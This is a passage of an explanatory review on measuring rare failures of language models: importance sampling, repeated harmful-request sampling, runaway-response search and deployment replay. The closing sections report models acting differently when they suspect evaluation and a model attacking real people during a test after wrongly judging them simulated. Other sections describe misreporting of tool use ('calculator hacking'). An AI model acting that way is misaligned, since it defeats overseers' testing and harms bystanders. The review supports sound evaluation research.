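2. Draw N problems from Q, run the model on them and keep the failures. N ranged from 500 to 100,000.
3. For each blank, calculate the share of failures with each value, weighting every failure by P/Q. Without the weights, values that Q already draws often would look more dangerous than they are.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares, or leave it alone if the round produced no failures.
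5. After ten rounds, mix in the original distribution, so that the final one is (1 − λ)Q + λP. Use this mixture to draw the problems for the estimate and to calculate their weights.

The last step limits the damage from under-coverage. The mixture draws each problem at least λ times as often as P does, so no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ is 0.1.

If every failure involves 35 × 43 and each round finds some failures, ten rounds raise the probability of drawing 35 from 11% to 69%, and of drawing 43 from under 2% to 66%. After mixing with λ = 0.1, the product appears in about 41% of draws, up from one in 540.

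Q draws each blank independently, which makes it easy to learn but wastes samples when failures depend on combinations of values. If a model failed on 35 × 43 and 15 × 47, raising the probabilities of all four numbers would also produce many problems containing 35 × 47 and 15 × 43, which the model might answer correctly.

### How much sampling it saves

The 156-fold saving comes from Gemini on the pineapple problem with 16 votes, where the failures were most concentrated. The largest saving on any other template was about 16-fold. The median saving was only 2.8-fold across the 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes that Kim and colleagues report with λ at 0.1. The method saved nothing on a popcorn problem that Gemini failed 2.6% of the time with 16 votes, because the failures were too spread out.

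Even the 156-fold figure depends on choosing the right N. Kim and colleagues tried several values and reported the one with the best trade-off, which a user would not know in advance. Elsewhere they report an interval for the same case from a million queries, whose width implies a saving of about 34-fold. They also count a problem and all its votes as one query, so a million queries with 16 votes each means 16 million answers. This doesn't affect the comparison with plain sampling, but it makes the method more expensive to run than the query count suggests.

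The researchers checked their intervals by drawing 100 separate samples for each setting and counting how many of the resulting 99% intervals contained the reference value. They calculated savings only for settings where at least 98 intervals did. This check is sensible in a study, but a user who doesn't know the true rate cannot apply it.

They could do this because they had already run each model on the possible problems, about 100,000 per template, and stored the results. At that scale, an evaluator could test every problem. The pineapple template has only 81,000 problems, while the largest samples used a million queries. The experiment shows that the estimator works where the answer is already known. The method would be most useful for input spaces too large to test in full, but nobody can yet confirm that failures cluster as tightly there.

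### Ranking models that almost never fail

The table gives the estimated failure rates with 16 votes. A dash means that the researchers saw no failures.

| Problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish lengths | 0.0614% | 0.0254% | 0.0328% |
| Fog over a city | 0.0216% | – | – |
| Dice | 7.21% | 2.55% | 0.335% |
| Student hobbies | 0.929% | – | – |
| Popcorn | 4.47% | 0.371% | 2.59% |
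| Sugar and water | 0.0203% | – | – |
| Pineapples | 0.308% | – | 0.0953% |
| Juggling balls | 0.114% | 0.0517% | – |
| Eggs on tables | – | 0.161% | – |

On the fish problem, all three models are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen fails about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. A test of 1,000 such problems would probably miss this difference, since even Qwen has a 54% chance of a perfect score. By the formula for comparing two small rates, plain sampling would need about 53,000 problems per model to separate Qwen from gpt-oss, and about 830,000 to separate gpt-oss from Gemini. The 99% intervals from importance sampling separate all three.

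A benchmark on which every model scores close to 100% can therefore still rank them, but the ranking may not carry over to other problems. Gpt-oss has the lowest failure rate on fish and popcorn, Gemini has the lowest on dice, and gpt-oss is the only model that failed on eggs. If we count a dash as zero, the average failure rate over the nine templates is 0.35% for gpt-oss and 0.34% for Gemini, but gpt-oss fails nearly eight times as often as Gemini on dice, and Gemini fails seven times as often as gpt-oss on popcorn. Which of the two fails less often for a given user would depend on the mix of problems that user sends.

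Kim and colleagues also count every wrong answer equally. In the printed examples for the fish problem, Qwen answers 24.75% instead of 25%, while gpt-oss misreads a 1,920-foot whale as 192 feet long and answers 100% instead of 10%. If these errors were typical and severity were measured by their size in percentage points, gpt-oss's expected loss would be about 150 times Qwen's, although it fails less than half as often. One example per model is not evidence that these errors are typical, but the calculation shows how easily accounting for severity could reverse the ranking.

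The method can also weight failures by severity. Replacing f(z) with the mean severity of the model's answer to z gives the expected loss and leaves the derivation unchanged. The search would then need to favour severe failures as well as frequent ones, and it would have even fewer examples to learn from.

### Measuring against extrapolating

Importance sampling makes no assumption about the shape of a tail. An evaluator who uses it to estimate a failure rate of 0.0254% has seen the model fail many times and has only corrected for how often such problems occur. Jones and colleagues' forecasts can predict failures in a model that has not failed yet, but they depend on a straight-line trend continuing beyond the data.

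The search needs some failures to start from. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and each of ten rounds draws 10,000 problems, there is a 37% chance that no round finds a failure and Q never changes. In the study, gpt-oss with 8 votes produced no failures on four of the nine templates, and Gemini produced none on five, so Kim and colleagues left those model-template pairs out of the savings results. These were the most reliable pairs, for which a method like this would be most valuable. The lowest rate they did estimate was 0.017%, which is 17 times the "five nines" rate of 0.001% in the paper's title.

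For pairs without failures, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate. That is the correct 99% limit for a million independent trials, but the stored sets contained only about 100,000 results, and drawing from the same results repeatedly adds no information. With 100,000 trials and no failures, the limit is ten times higher, at 0.0053%. Gpt-oss and Gemini therefore both beat Qwen on the fog problem, but the data don't show which of the two is better.

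Sampling more heavily where one kind of failure clusters can make another kind harder to find. If a separate fault affects one problem in 100,000 and the learned Q almost never draws those problems, the test will probably miss it. With λ at 0.1, only about 10,000 of 100,000 draws come from the original distribution, which leaves a 90% chance of missing the fault, compared with 37% for a plain sample of the same size. The interval does not reflect a missed fault, because its width depends only on the failures that occurred in the sample. An evaluator could guard against this by raising λ or running a separate plain sample, though either would reduce the savings.

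*Estimating tail risk in neural networks* argues for methods that don't need to find a failing input, because they could detect a broader range of catastrophic behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares importance sampling with one such approach, which extrapolates a probability from a model's internal activations. This approach doesn't need a first failure, but it again requires assuming that a pattern continues where there are no data.

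Kim and colleagues' estimates also apply only to their templates. They don't cover larger numbers, different wording or a user who often asks a particular problem, such as 35 times 43. The researchers want to extend the method to safety guardrails, computer code, and medical and legal questions, but those requests have no short list of blanks to vary. Someone would first have to describe them using features that an evaluator can sample. Failures with a single cause would look scattered if that description left out the feature causing them.

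## Rare harmful answers and runaway responses

Kim and colleagues could easily count rare mistakes because their problems came from templates and a formula gave each right answer. Such templates and formulas are rarely available for severe failures in ordinary use. Whether a response is harmful usually depends on the whole text, and a model may answer the same question differently each time.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how to estimate the probability that a model, given inputs from a precisely defined distribution, will produce an output too rare to turn up in a random sample. Wu and Hilton studied a very simple case. They fed random strings of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) to tiny language models with one to four layers, and asked how often the model would rate a particular token as the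 most likely to come next. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then compared estimation methods, each limited to 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, ahead of extrapolation from the model's internal activations. But developers can easily filter out a single token, and Wu and Hilton say that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs.

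Two 2026 studies estimate tails for whole responses. One asks a model the same question many times and looks for rare answers. The other searches for rare prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive text.

### The same request 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around refusals. They first took a single answer to each request, using the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each with ordinary randomness. An automated judge graded the answers from 0 to 1, and those graded 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

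| Model | Requests answered harmfully, single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave five harmful answers. Angell and colleagues report that Llama then had fewer requests with a harmful answer than Qwen until about 1,000 samples per request, and more after that. (The model is named "Llama-3.2-8B" in the paper's text, but that is not one of the five models, and only Llama-3.1-8B fits the numbers.) Llama also did better in a separate test with 100 answers to each of 100 of the requests, giving at least one harmful answer to 11% of them, compared with 17% for Qwen. That gap is only slightly larger than one standard error, while the ten-point gap in the other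 direction after 10,000 samples is about 2.7 standard errors, so the evidence that Llama does worse at 10,000 samples is stronger than the evidence that it does better at 100.

With this many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to have given one to about 63% of requests. Olmo's result suggests that the judge is more accurate than this. Even if all of Olmo's flagged answers were mistakes, the error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000, and mistakes at that rate would make Llama-3.1-8B appear to have given a harmful answer to only 18% of requests. But the judge may wrongly flag one model's refusals more often than another's because of their style, and a modest difference in error rates could produce the gap between Llama and Qwen.

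### How repetition changes the order

If a model has probability p of giving a harmful answer to a request, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts at that request is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose model J has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on a fifth of requests and never gives one on the others. Model K has only a 0.02% chance, but on four-fifths of requests.

| Attempts per request | Model J | Model K | Lower share |
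|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.016% | K |
| 100 | 12.7% | 1.6% | K |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 14.5% | K |
| 10,000 | 20.0% | 69.2% | J |

The ranking of the two models reverses at about 1,400 attempts. K is better for people who ask once, because it gives a twelfth as many harmful answers as J. J is better against someone who will ask 10,000 times, because it keeps refusing most of the requests it refuses, however often they are repeated. Neither model changes during the test, so the reversal comes entirely from the number of attempts. An evaluator should decide how persistent an attacker is likely to be before choosing which column of results to use.

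A count of requests with at least one harmful answer also becomes less informative as attempts increase. Any request with a nonzero probability p of a harmful answer per attempt eventually counts as a failure, and almost all requests already do for Llama-3.2-1B. Estimating p directly avoids this problem.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They changed a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this less safe variant, and reweighted them to estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers. They used the cross-entropy method to choose a variant that stayed reasonably close to the original. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 samples from the original model.

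The match is weak evidence about the rarest failures. When p is 1 in 10,000, a plain sample of 10,000 contains one harmful answer on average, and a count of one is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests on which plain sampling had found no harmful answers, which made up 82% of the requests for Olmo.

Checking estimates of even rarer failures would take too much computing when a judge model defines the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore tests its method, which retrains a model to fail more often, mainly on whether a particular token appears in a response. The researchers could calculate these rates accurately from the probability the model gives the token at each step, even if the token never appeared. For rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than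 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With GPT-2 Small and 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. That is very accurate for such rare events, but too coarse to rank two models whose rates differ by a factor of five.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from Angell's method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They used it to estimate how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers in three categories of request. Over five runs of 1,024 samples each, their average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Plain sampling would probably have done better. The true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the average of five plain samples of the same size would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% of the true rates.

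The variant in this test gave harmful answers about as rarely as the original model, or more rarely, so it could not save much. Liu and colleagues were proposing a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully as its inventors did. Even so, their results show that the saving depends on finding a good variant. This is a problem for rankings because an evaluator might find a good variant of one model and a poor one of the other.

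They also showed that an estimate can be far too low when an evaluator lowers the severity threshold after sampling. They used Angell's method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, and the estimate was within about 3% of the reference rate. When they reused the same samples for a threshold of 4, the estimate was 36% too low, and at 3 it was 58% too low, because a variant aimed at the most toxic stories produces too few of the milder ones. Comparing two models at several thresholds may therefore require new samples for each threshold.

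Angell's method also needs access to a model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude without the developer's help.

### Paraphrases and unseen questions

Small changes in a request's wording can affect the risk of a harmful answer more than the choice of model does. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful answers. They then estimated the probability that each paraphrase would get one. The table shows two of the requests, with the riskiest paraphrase for each model.

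| Request | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender, original wording | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 7 million | 0 |
| Riskiest paraphrase | 0.15% | 0.14% | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes, original wording | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Riskiest paraphrase | 19% | 28% | 45% |

On the gender request, Qwen has the lowest estimate for the original wording and by far the highest for the riskiest paraphrase. On the xenophobia request, Phi-4 and Llama swap places. The smallest figures are not very reliable, because the researchers could not verify a rate of 1 in 200 billion, and Qwen's zero means only that the sample contained no harmful answers. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates also exaggerates the effect of rewording.

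However, fresh samples from the original models confirm that the effect is large. The researchers sampled 100 answers per request. Switching to the riskiest paraphrase raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama, from 17% to 64% for Qwen and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. With either wording, Phi-4 was the safest of the three, and the gap between Llama and Qwen was too small to rank them.

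Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the risk from unseen questions. If F is the share of tested questions with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

1 − F^n.

For example, if 1% of tested questions exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new questions does is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because both sets contained paraphrases of the same requests.

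The formula also does not extrapolate. If no tested question exceeds τ, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many new questions arrive. Angell and colleagues held out 70% of their questions at random, so the riskiest question had a 70% chance of being among those they had not tested. Jones and colleagues' straight-line forecast is meant to cover such cases, and better estimates for each tested question could make it more accurate.

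### Runaway responses and subset simulation

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model write far too much. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One severity score is the length of the response, with a failure at 20,000 tokens. The other, which they used only on the open-weight models, measures repetition:

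r = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄.

Here D₂ is the share of two-token sequences in the response that are distinct, and D₃ and D₄ are the corresponding shares for sequences of three and four tokens. If half the sequences of each length are distinct, r is 0.875. An r of 0.99 or more counts as a failure. Such responses are more wasteful than dangerous, but the computing they use can be expensive.

The method, called RareTrap, needs only a model's prompts and responses. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into a 40-token prompt using a small "surrogate" model's token representations. This gives an exact, repeatable reference distribution. The open-weight models always gave the same response to the same prompt, so the prompt was the only source of randomness.

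To find rare failures, RareTrap uses subset simulation, a method that Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced for engineering in 2001. It splits a rare event F into a series of more common ones, F₁, F₂ and so on, each contained in the one before:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_(m−1)).

Each factor is the chance of reaching the next threshold, given that the response has already passed the last one. These chances are large enough to measure with a modest sample. In one run, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reaches 20,000 tokens:

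| Prompts in the set | Next threshold | Share reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random prompts | 637 tokens | 10% |
| 1,000 prompts with responses of at least 637 tokens | 1,267 tokens | 10% |
| 1,000 prompts with responses of at least 1,267 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 93% |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%. The method sets each intermediate threshold as it runs, at the length that a tenth of the current responses reach. To build the next set, it keeps the prompts behind those responses and makes small random changes to the numbers that generated each prompt. It accepts a new prompt only if the response still passes the threshold, and a further acceptance rule keeps the numbers consistent with the original bell curve.

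This run took 2,800 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced about 26 runaway responses, enough for a standard error of about 20% of the estimated rate, so subset simulation saves few responses when the rate is near 1%. It is more useful for rarer failures. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 responses to estimate a 0.023% chance that a response would reach 6,000 tokens. A random sample of that size would contain fewer than one such response on average.

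The Nemotron run also shows why extrapolating from moderate severities can fail. The length cutoff for the longest 1% of responses is 630 tokens higher than for the longest 10%. If the tail were exponential, each further tenfold drop in probability would add another 630 tokens, and the chance of reaching 20,000 tokens would be about 1 in 10^32. The measured chance is almost 1 in 100, because most responses that pass 1,267 tokens do not stop. Subset simulation can find such a jump because it observes responses at every stage. But it needs moderately long responses to lead towards the runaway ones, so it could miss a failure that appears without warning among prompts with short responses.

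### Rankings under different prompts

Eshra and colleagues compared two recent models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, on two prompt distributions from different surrogates:

| Failure | Surrogate | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3.8-27B | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 5.0% | Nemotron, 1.2 times |
| Repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.61% | 0.088% | Nemotron, 7 times |
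| Length | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.13% | 7.2% | Qwen, 55 times |
| Length | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.67% | 8.6% | Qwen, 13 times |

Nemotron's repetition rate is higher than Qwen's with both sets of prompts, 1.2 times as high with one set and 7 times as high with the other. The smaller ratio is only about one standard error from a tie, even if we generously assume that the prompts in each set are independent. Qwen is clearly worse on length, so neither model has the better tail overall. A company that pays by the token would probably care more about length.

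Changing the surrogate can move a single model's rate even further. Eshra and colleagues report changes of up to two orders of magnitude, and the largest in their main results is about 59-fold. Using Nemotron-Nano as its own surrogate raises its rate of overlong responses from 0.93% to 54.5%. OLMo-3-7B's rate is only 0.39% when it is its own surrogate, so it looks about 140 times safer than Nemotron-Nano. On shared prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, OLMo has the higher rate, at 1.6%. Only the shared prompts give a fair comparison, and the gap there is small enough to be due to chance.

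Other settings also affect the estimates. For Qwen3-14B, doubling the prompt length from 40 to 80 surrogate tokens cut the estimated rate of overlong responses from 0.39% to 0.086%. Eshra and colleagues recommend keeping these settings fixed in any comparison, which makes the test fair to both models but leaves open which settings best represent the prompts that matter.

Among the closed models, GPT-5.4 had an estimated 1.3% chance of reaching 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two ran at different levels of reasoning effort, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude. If none of the blocked prompts led to a long response, Claude's rate on the rest would be about 0.12%, still roughly a tenth of GPT-5.4's. The comparison therefore covers the models together with their filters and settings, which makes it more useful to customers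 than to researchers who want to compare the models themselves.

### Noise, ties and unchecked estimates

Some of RareTrap's results are inconsistent, which shows how noisy single runs are. Any response that reaches 100,000 tokens has also reached 20,000, so the probability of reaching the higher limit cannot be greater. Yet the estimates for Nemotron-Nano were 1.5% at 100,000 tokens and 0.93% at 20,000, and those for Qwen3-14B were 0.76% at 32,768 tokens and 0.39% at 20,000. Differences of up to a factor of two between models may therefore mean little unless the evaluator repeats the runs.

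Eshra and colleagues checked the method against plain sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those checks, so their smallest estimates remain unverified.

Ties can also bias the estimates and make a model with many identical responses look safer than it is. Many prompts may produce responses of the same length, and different random numbers may produce the same prompt. If 15% of responses reach a threshold because of ties, the method still multiplies by 10%, and three such steps would make the final estimate 3.4 times too low. In one run with Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two steps in a row, and the researchers gave no estimate.

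The best method for estimating rare events can depend on whether the evaluator is more concerned about overestimates or underestimates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied a close relative of subset simulation to Wu and Hilton's rare-event estimation problem. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the older method of extrapolating from activations on two of the three models tested and nearly tied with it on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

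RareTrap's prompts are also unlike anything most people would type, since they are mostly meaningless strings of characters from several writing systems. Phi-4-reasoning produced runaway responses to all 200 of them, each reaching 20,000 tokens. Many of the responses correctly identified the prompt as unreadable, and some included a plan to ask for clarification, but the text continued anyway. One response from GPT-OSS-20B kept repeating the words "Wait, I'm stuck." Eshra and colleagues present their rates as controlled measurements for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see these failures. Estimating that would require prompts from real use.

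## Predicting misbehaviour rates by replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had new models continue past ChatGPT conversations and used the replies to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release. They avoided the problem of artificial prompts by starting with messages that users had sent. The reference distribution is therefore recent traffic, excluding some conversations, such as those with file attachments or from business accounts.

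### Counting misbehaviour

The researchers pick a user's message at random from recent traffic and delete everything after it in the conversation. The new model then writes the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply in 20 categories, with separate instructions for each. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine cover misaligned conduct, such as inventing the result of a web search. The share of replies flagged in a category is the forecast for that category. After release, the same graders examine the new model's real conversations, which shows how close the forecast was.

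In the main test, GPT-5.4 continued about 200,000 conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. The researchers compared the results with about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from its second and third weeks in use. They registered their forecasts before release, but improved the method and revised the forecasts afterwards. They looked at the production results only after finalising the revised forecasts.

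Because the same graders are used before and after release, comparing the two rates tests the forecast but not the graders' accuracy. If a grader wrongly flagged 20 harmless replies in every 100,000, both rates would include those mistakes and agree more closely as a result. An error rate that high matters because many of the measured rates are below 20 per 100,000. The graders also don't score severity, so a mild case counts as much as a serious one in the same category.

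### Results for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are difficult prompts from real traffic that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn failure rates on these prompts into rates in use, the researchers fitted a line to the logarithms of both rates for three earlier models. They could do this for nine of the disallowed-content categories. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

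| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast from difficult prompts | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
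| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median forecast error across several releases as a factor of 1.5. The forecast for "calculator hacking", which means using the browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to search the web, was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sixfold, but it tripled.

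The simulation was closer than its rivals mainly in categories where the rate changed substantially:

| Simulation closer than | Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Rate changed by less | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2's rate | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The second row makes the simulation look more useful for detecting change than it is. The columns group categories by outcome, so a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in the first column and by less than that in the second. A developer can't group categories this way before release, when only the simulation's forecast is available. By the published rates, that forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by at least 1.5 times in eight categories, and in four of them it was closer to the truth than GPT-5.2's rate was.

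The formal tests were also mixed. The simulation did not beat GPT-5.2's rates on the registered score (p = 0.66). It did beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory. The registered score gives rare categories very little weight, so the simulation's disadvantage on fabricated facts, a common failure, counted about 70 times as much as its advantage on extremism.

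### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users' conversations change. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations from its own users. Apart from chance, any difference between those replies and its replies in production must come from the replay environment. Comparing the replayed replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's users shows the effect of changing the conversations.

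Differences between the replay environment and production caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live product's; they have since fixed this. Errors from these differences can also cancel out other errors, so an accurate forecast in one category is weak evidence that the replay was realistic.

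Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers now think that using only the latest conversations might work better than sampling from a longer period.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions may depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge, shown a real continuation and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network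 services.

### Typical traffic and difficult prompts

Difficult prompts make failures common enough to compare in a small test. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of disallowed sexual content involving minors rose from 2.4 to 9.4 per 100,000 replies in real use, and from 0.9% to 8.7% on difficult prompts. Detecting this rise takes about 190,000 typical conversations or about 120 difficult prompts per model, according to the formula for comparing two small rates.

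Failure rates on difficult prompts are a poor measure of how common a failure is in practice. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence in real use, even though it failed more often on the difficult prompts about graphic violence (16.9%) than on those about sexual content (6.7%).

Testing on difficult prompts can also rank two models in the wrong order. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in actual use, but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on difficult prompts. The same reversal occurred between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation ranked the models correctly in both cases.

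Suppose one request in 10,000 is difficult, and a new model fails on 4% of those, compared with 2% for the old model. This adds only 0.2 failures per 100,000 requests. If failures on ordinary requests fall from 35 to 19 per 100,000, the new model is much safer in use, even though it fails twice as often on difficult requests. Someone worried about determined attackers might still prefer the old model.

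Across three releases, 13 disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. Three of the six that the difficult prompts missed were for extremism, where every model tied with a failure rate of zero on those prompts. Without those three, the simulation was right about nine of ten and the difficult prompts about seven, so the simulation's lead falls from five to two.

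Importance sampling could in principle combine the strengths of both approaches, but nobody recorded the probabilities needed to reweight the difficult prompts, so the fitted line is a crude substitute. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the difficult prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 in use, while the actual rate was 11.4.

### The lowest rate a replay can resolve

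Williams and colleagues estimate that they could reliably discover a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases on average, with a 99.5% chance of at least ten. The calculation assumes that their automated audit notices anything that occurs ten times. Their only evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before GPT-5.1's release.

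OpenAI gives a lower limit of one message in 200,000 for measuring a behaviour. A sample of 200,000 conversations contains one such case on average. Even the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 probably rests on two or three flagged replies. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably be absent from a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, but this would not help with failures that require capabilities earlier models lacked.

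Outside evaluators have less data and no access to private traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. By the rule of three, if a behaviour never appears in a sample of that size, its rate could still be as high as about 0.003%. In the main study, replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors were much larger in categories related to agents' work, which is rare in these conversations from 2023 and 2024.

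Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found anything misaligned in their replies to WildChat prompts. For 11 models, this ranking ordered 53 of 55 pairs the same way as Petri, a tool that invents scenarios to provoke high-stakes misbehaviour. The agreement may mean that ordinary conversations provide some information about severe failures. But they point out that Petri's overall scores may also depend mainly on common faults, in which case we could learn little about the tail from either ranking.

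### Models that suspect a test

A failure rate measured in testing predicts the rate in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Suppose model L fails 0.1% of the time when it classifies a conversation as a likely test and 2% of the time otherwise, while model M always fails 1% of the time. If L classifies 96% of test cases this way, its measured rate is 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2%, or about 0.18%, and it looks more than five times as safe as M. If it rarely does so in use, it fails about twice as often as M. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the ranking look more certain without correcting it.

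The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without acting on it, so the figure alone does not show how far the results were distorted. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

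Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

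This uncertainty already affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. It says they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

Replayed conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than traditional tests do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, and in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests. The traditional tests included mathematics and coding exams, which are easy to recognise.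 They did not include the difficult prompts, which also come from real users, so realism may not explain why the simulation predicted misbehaviour rates better than those prompts did.

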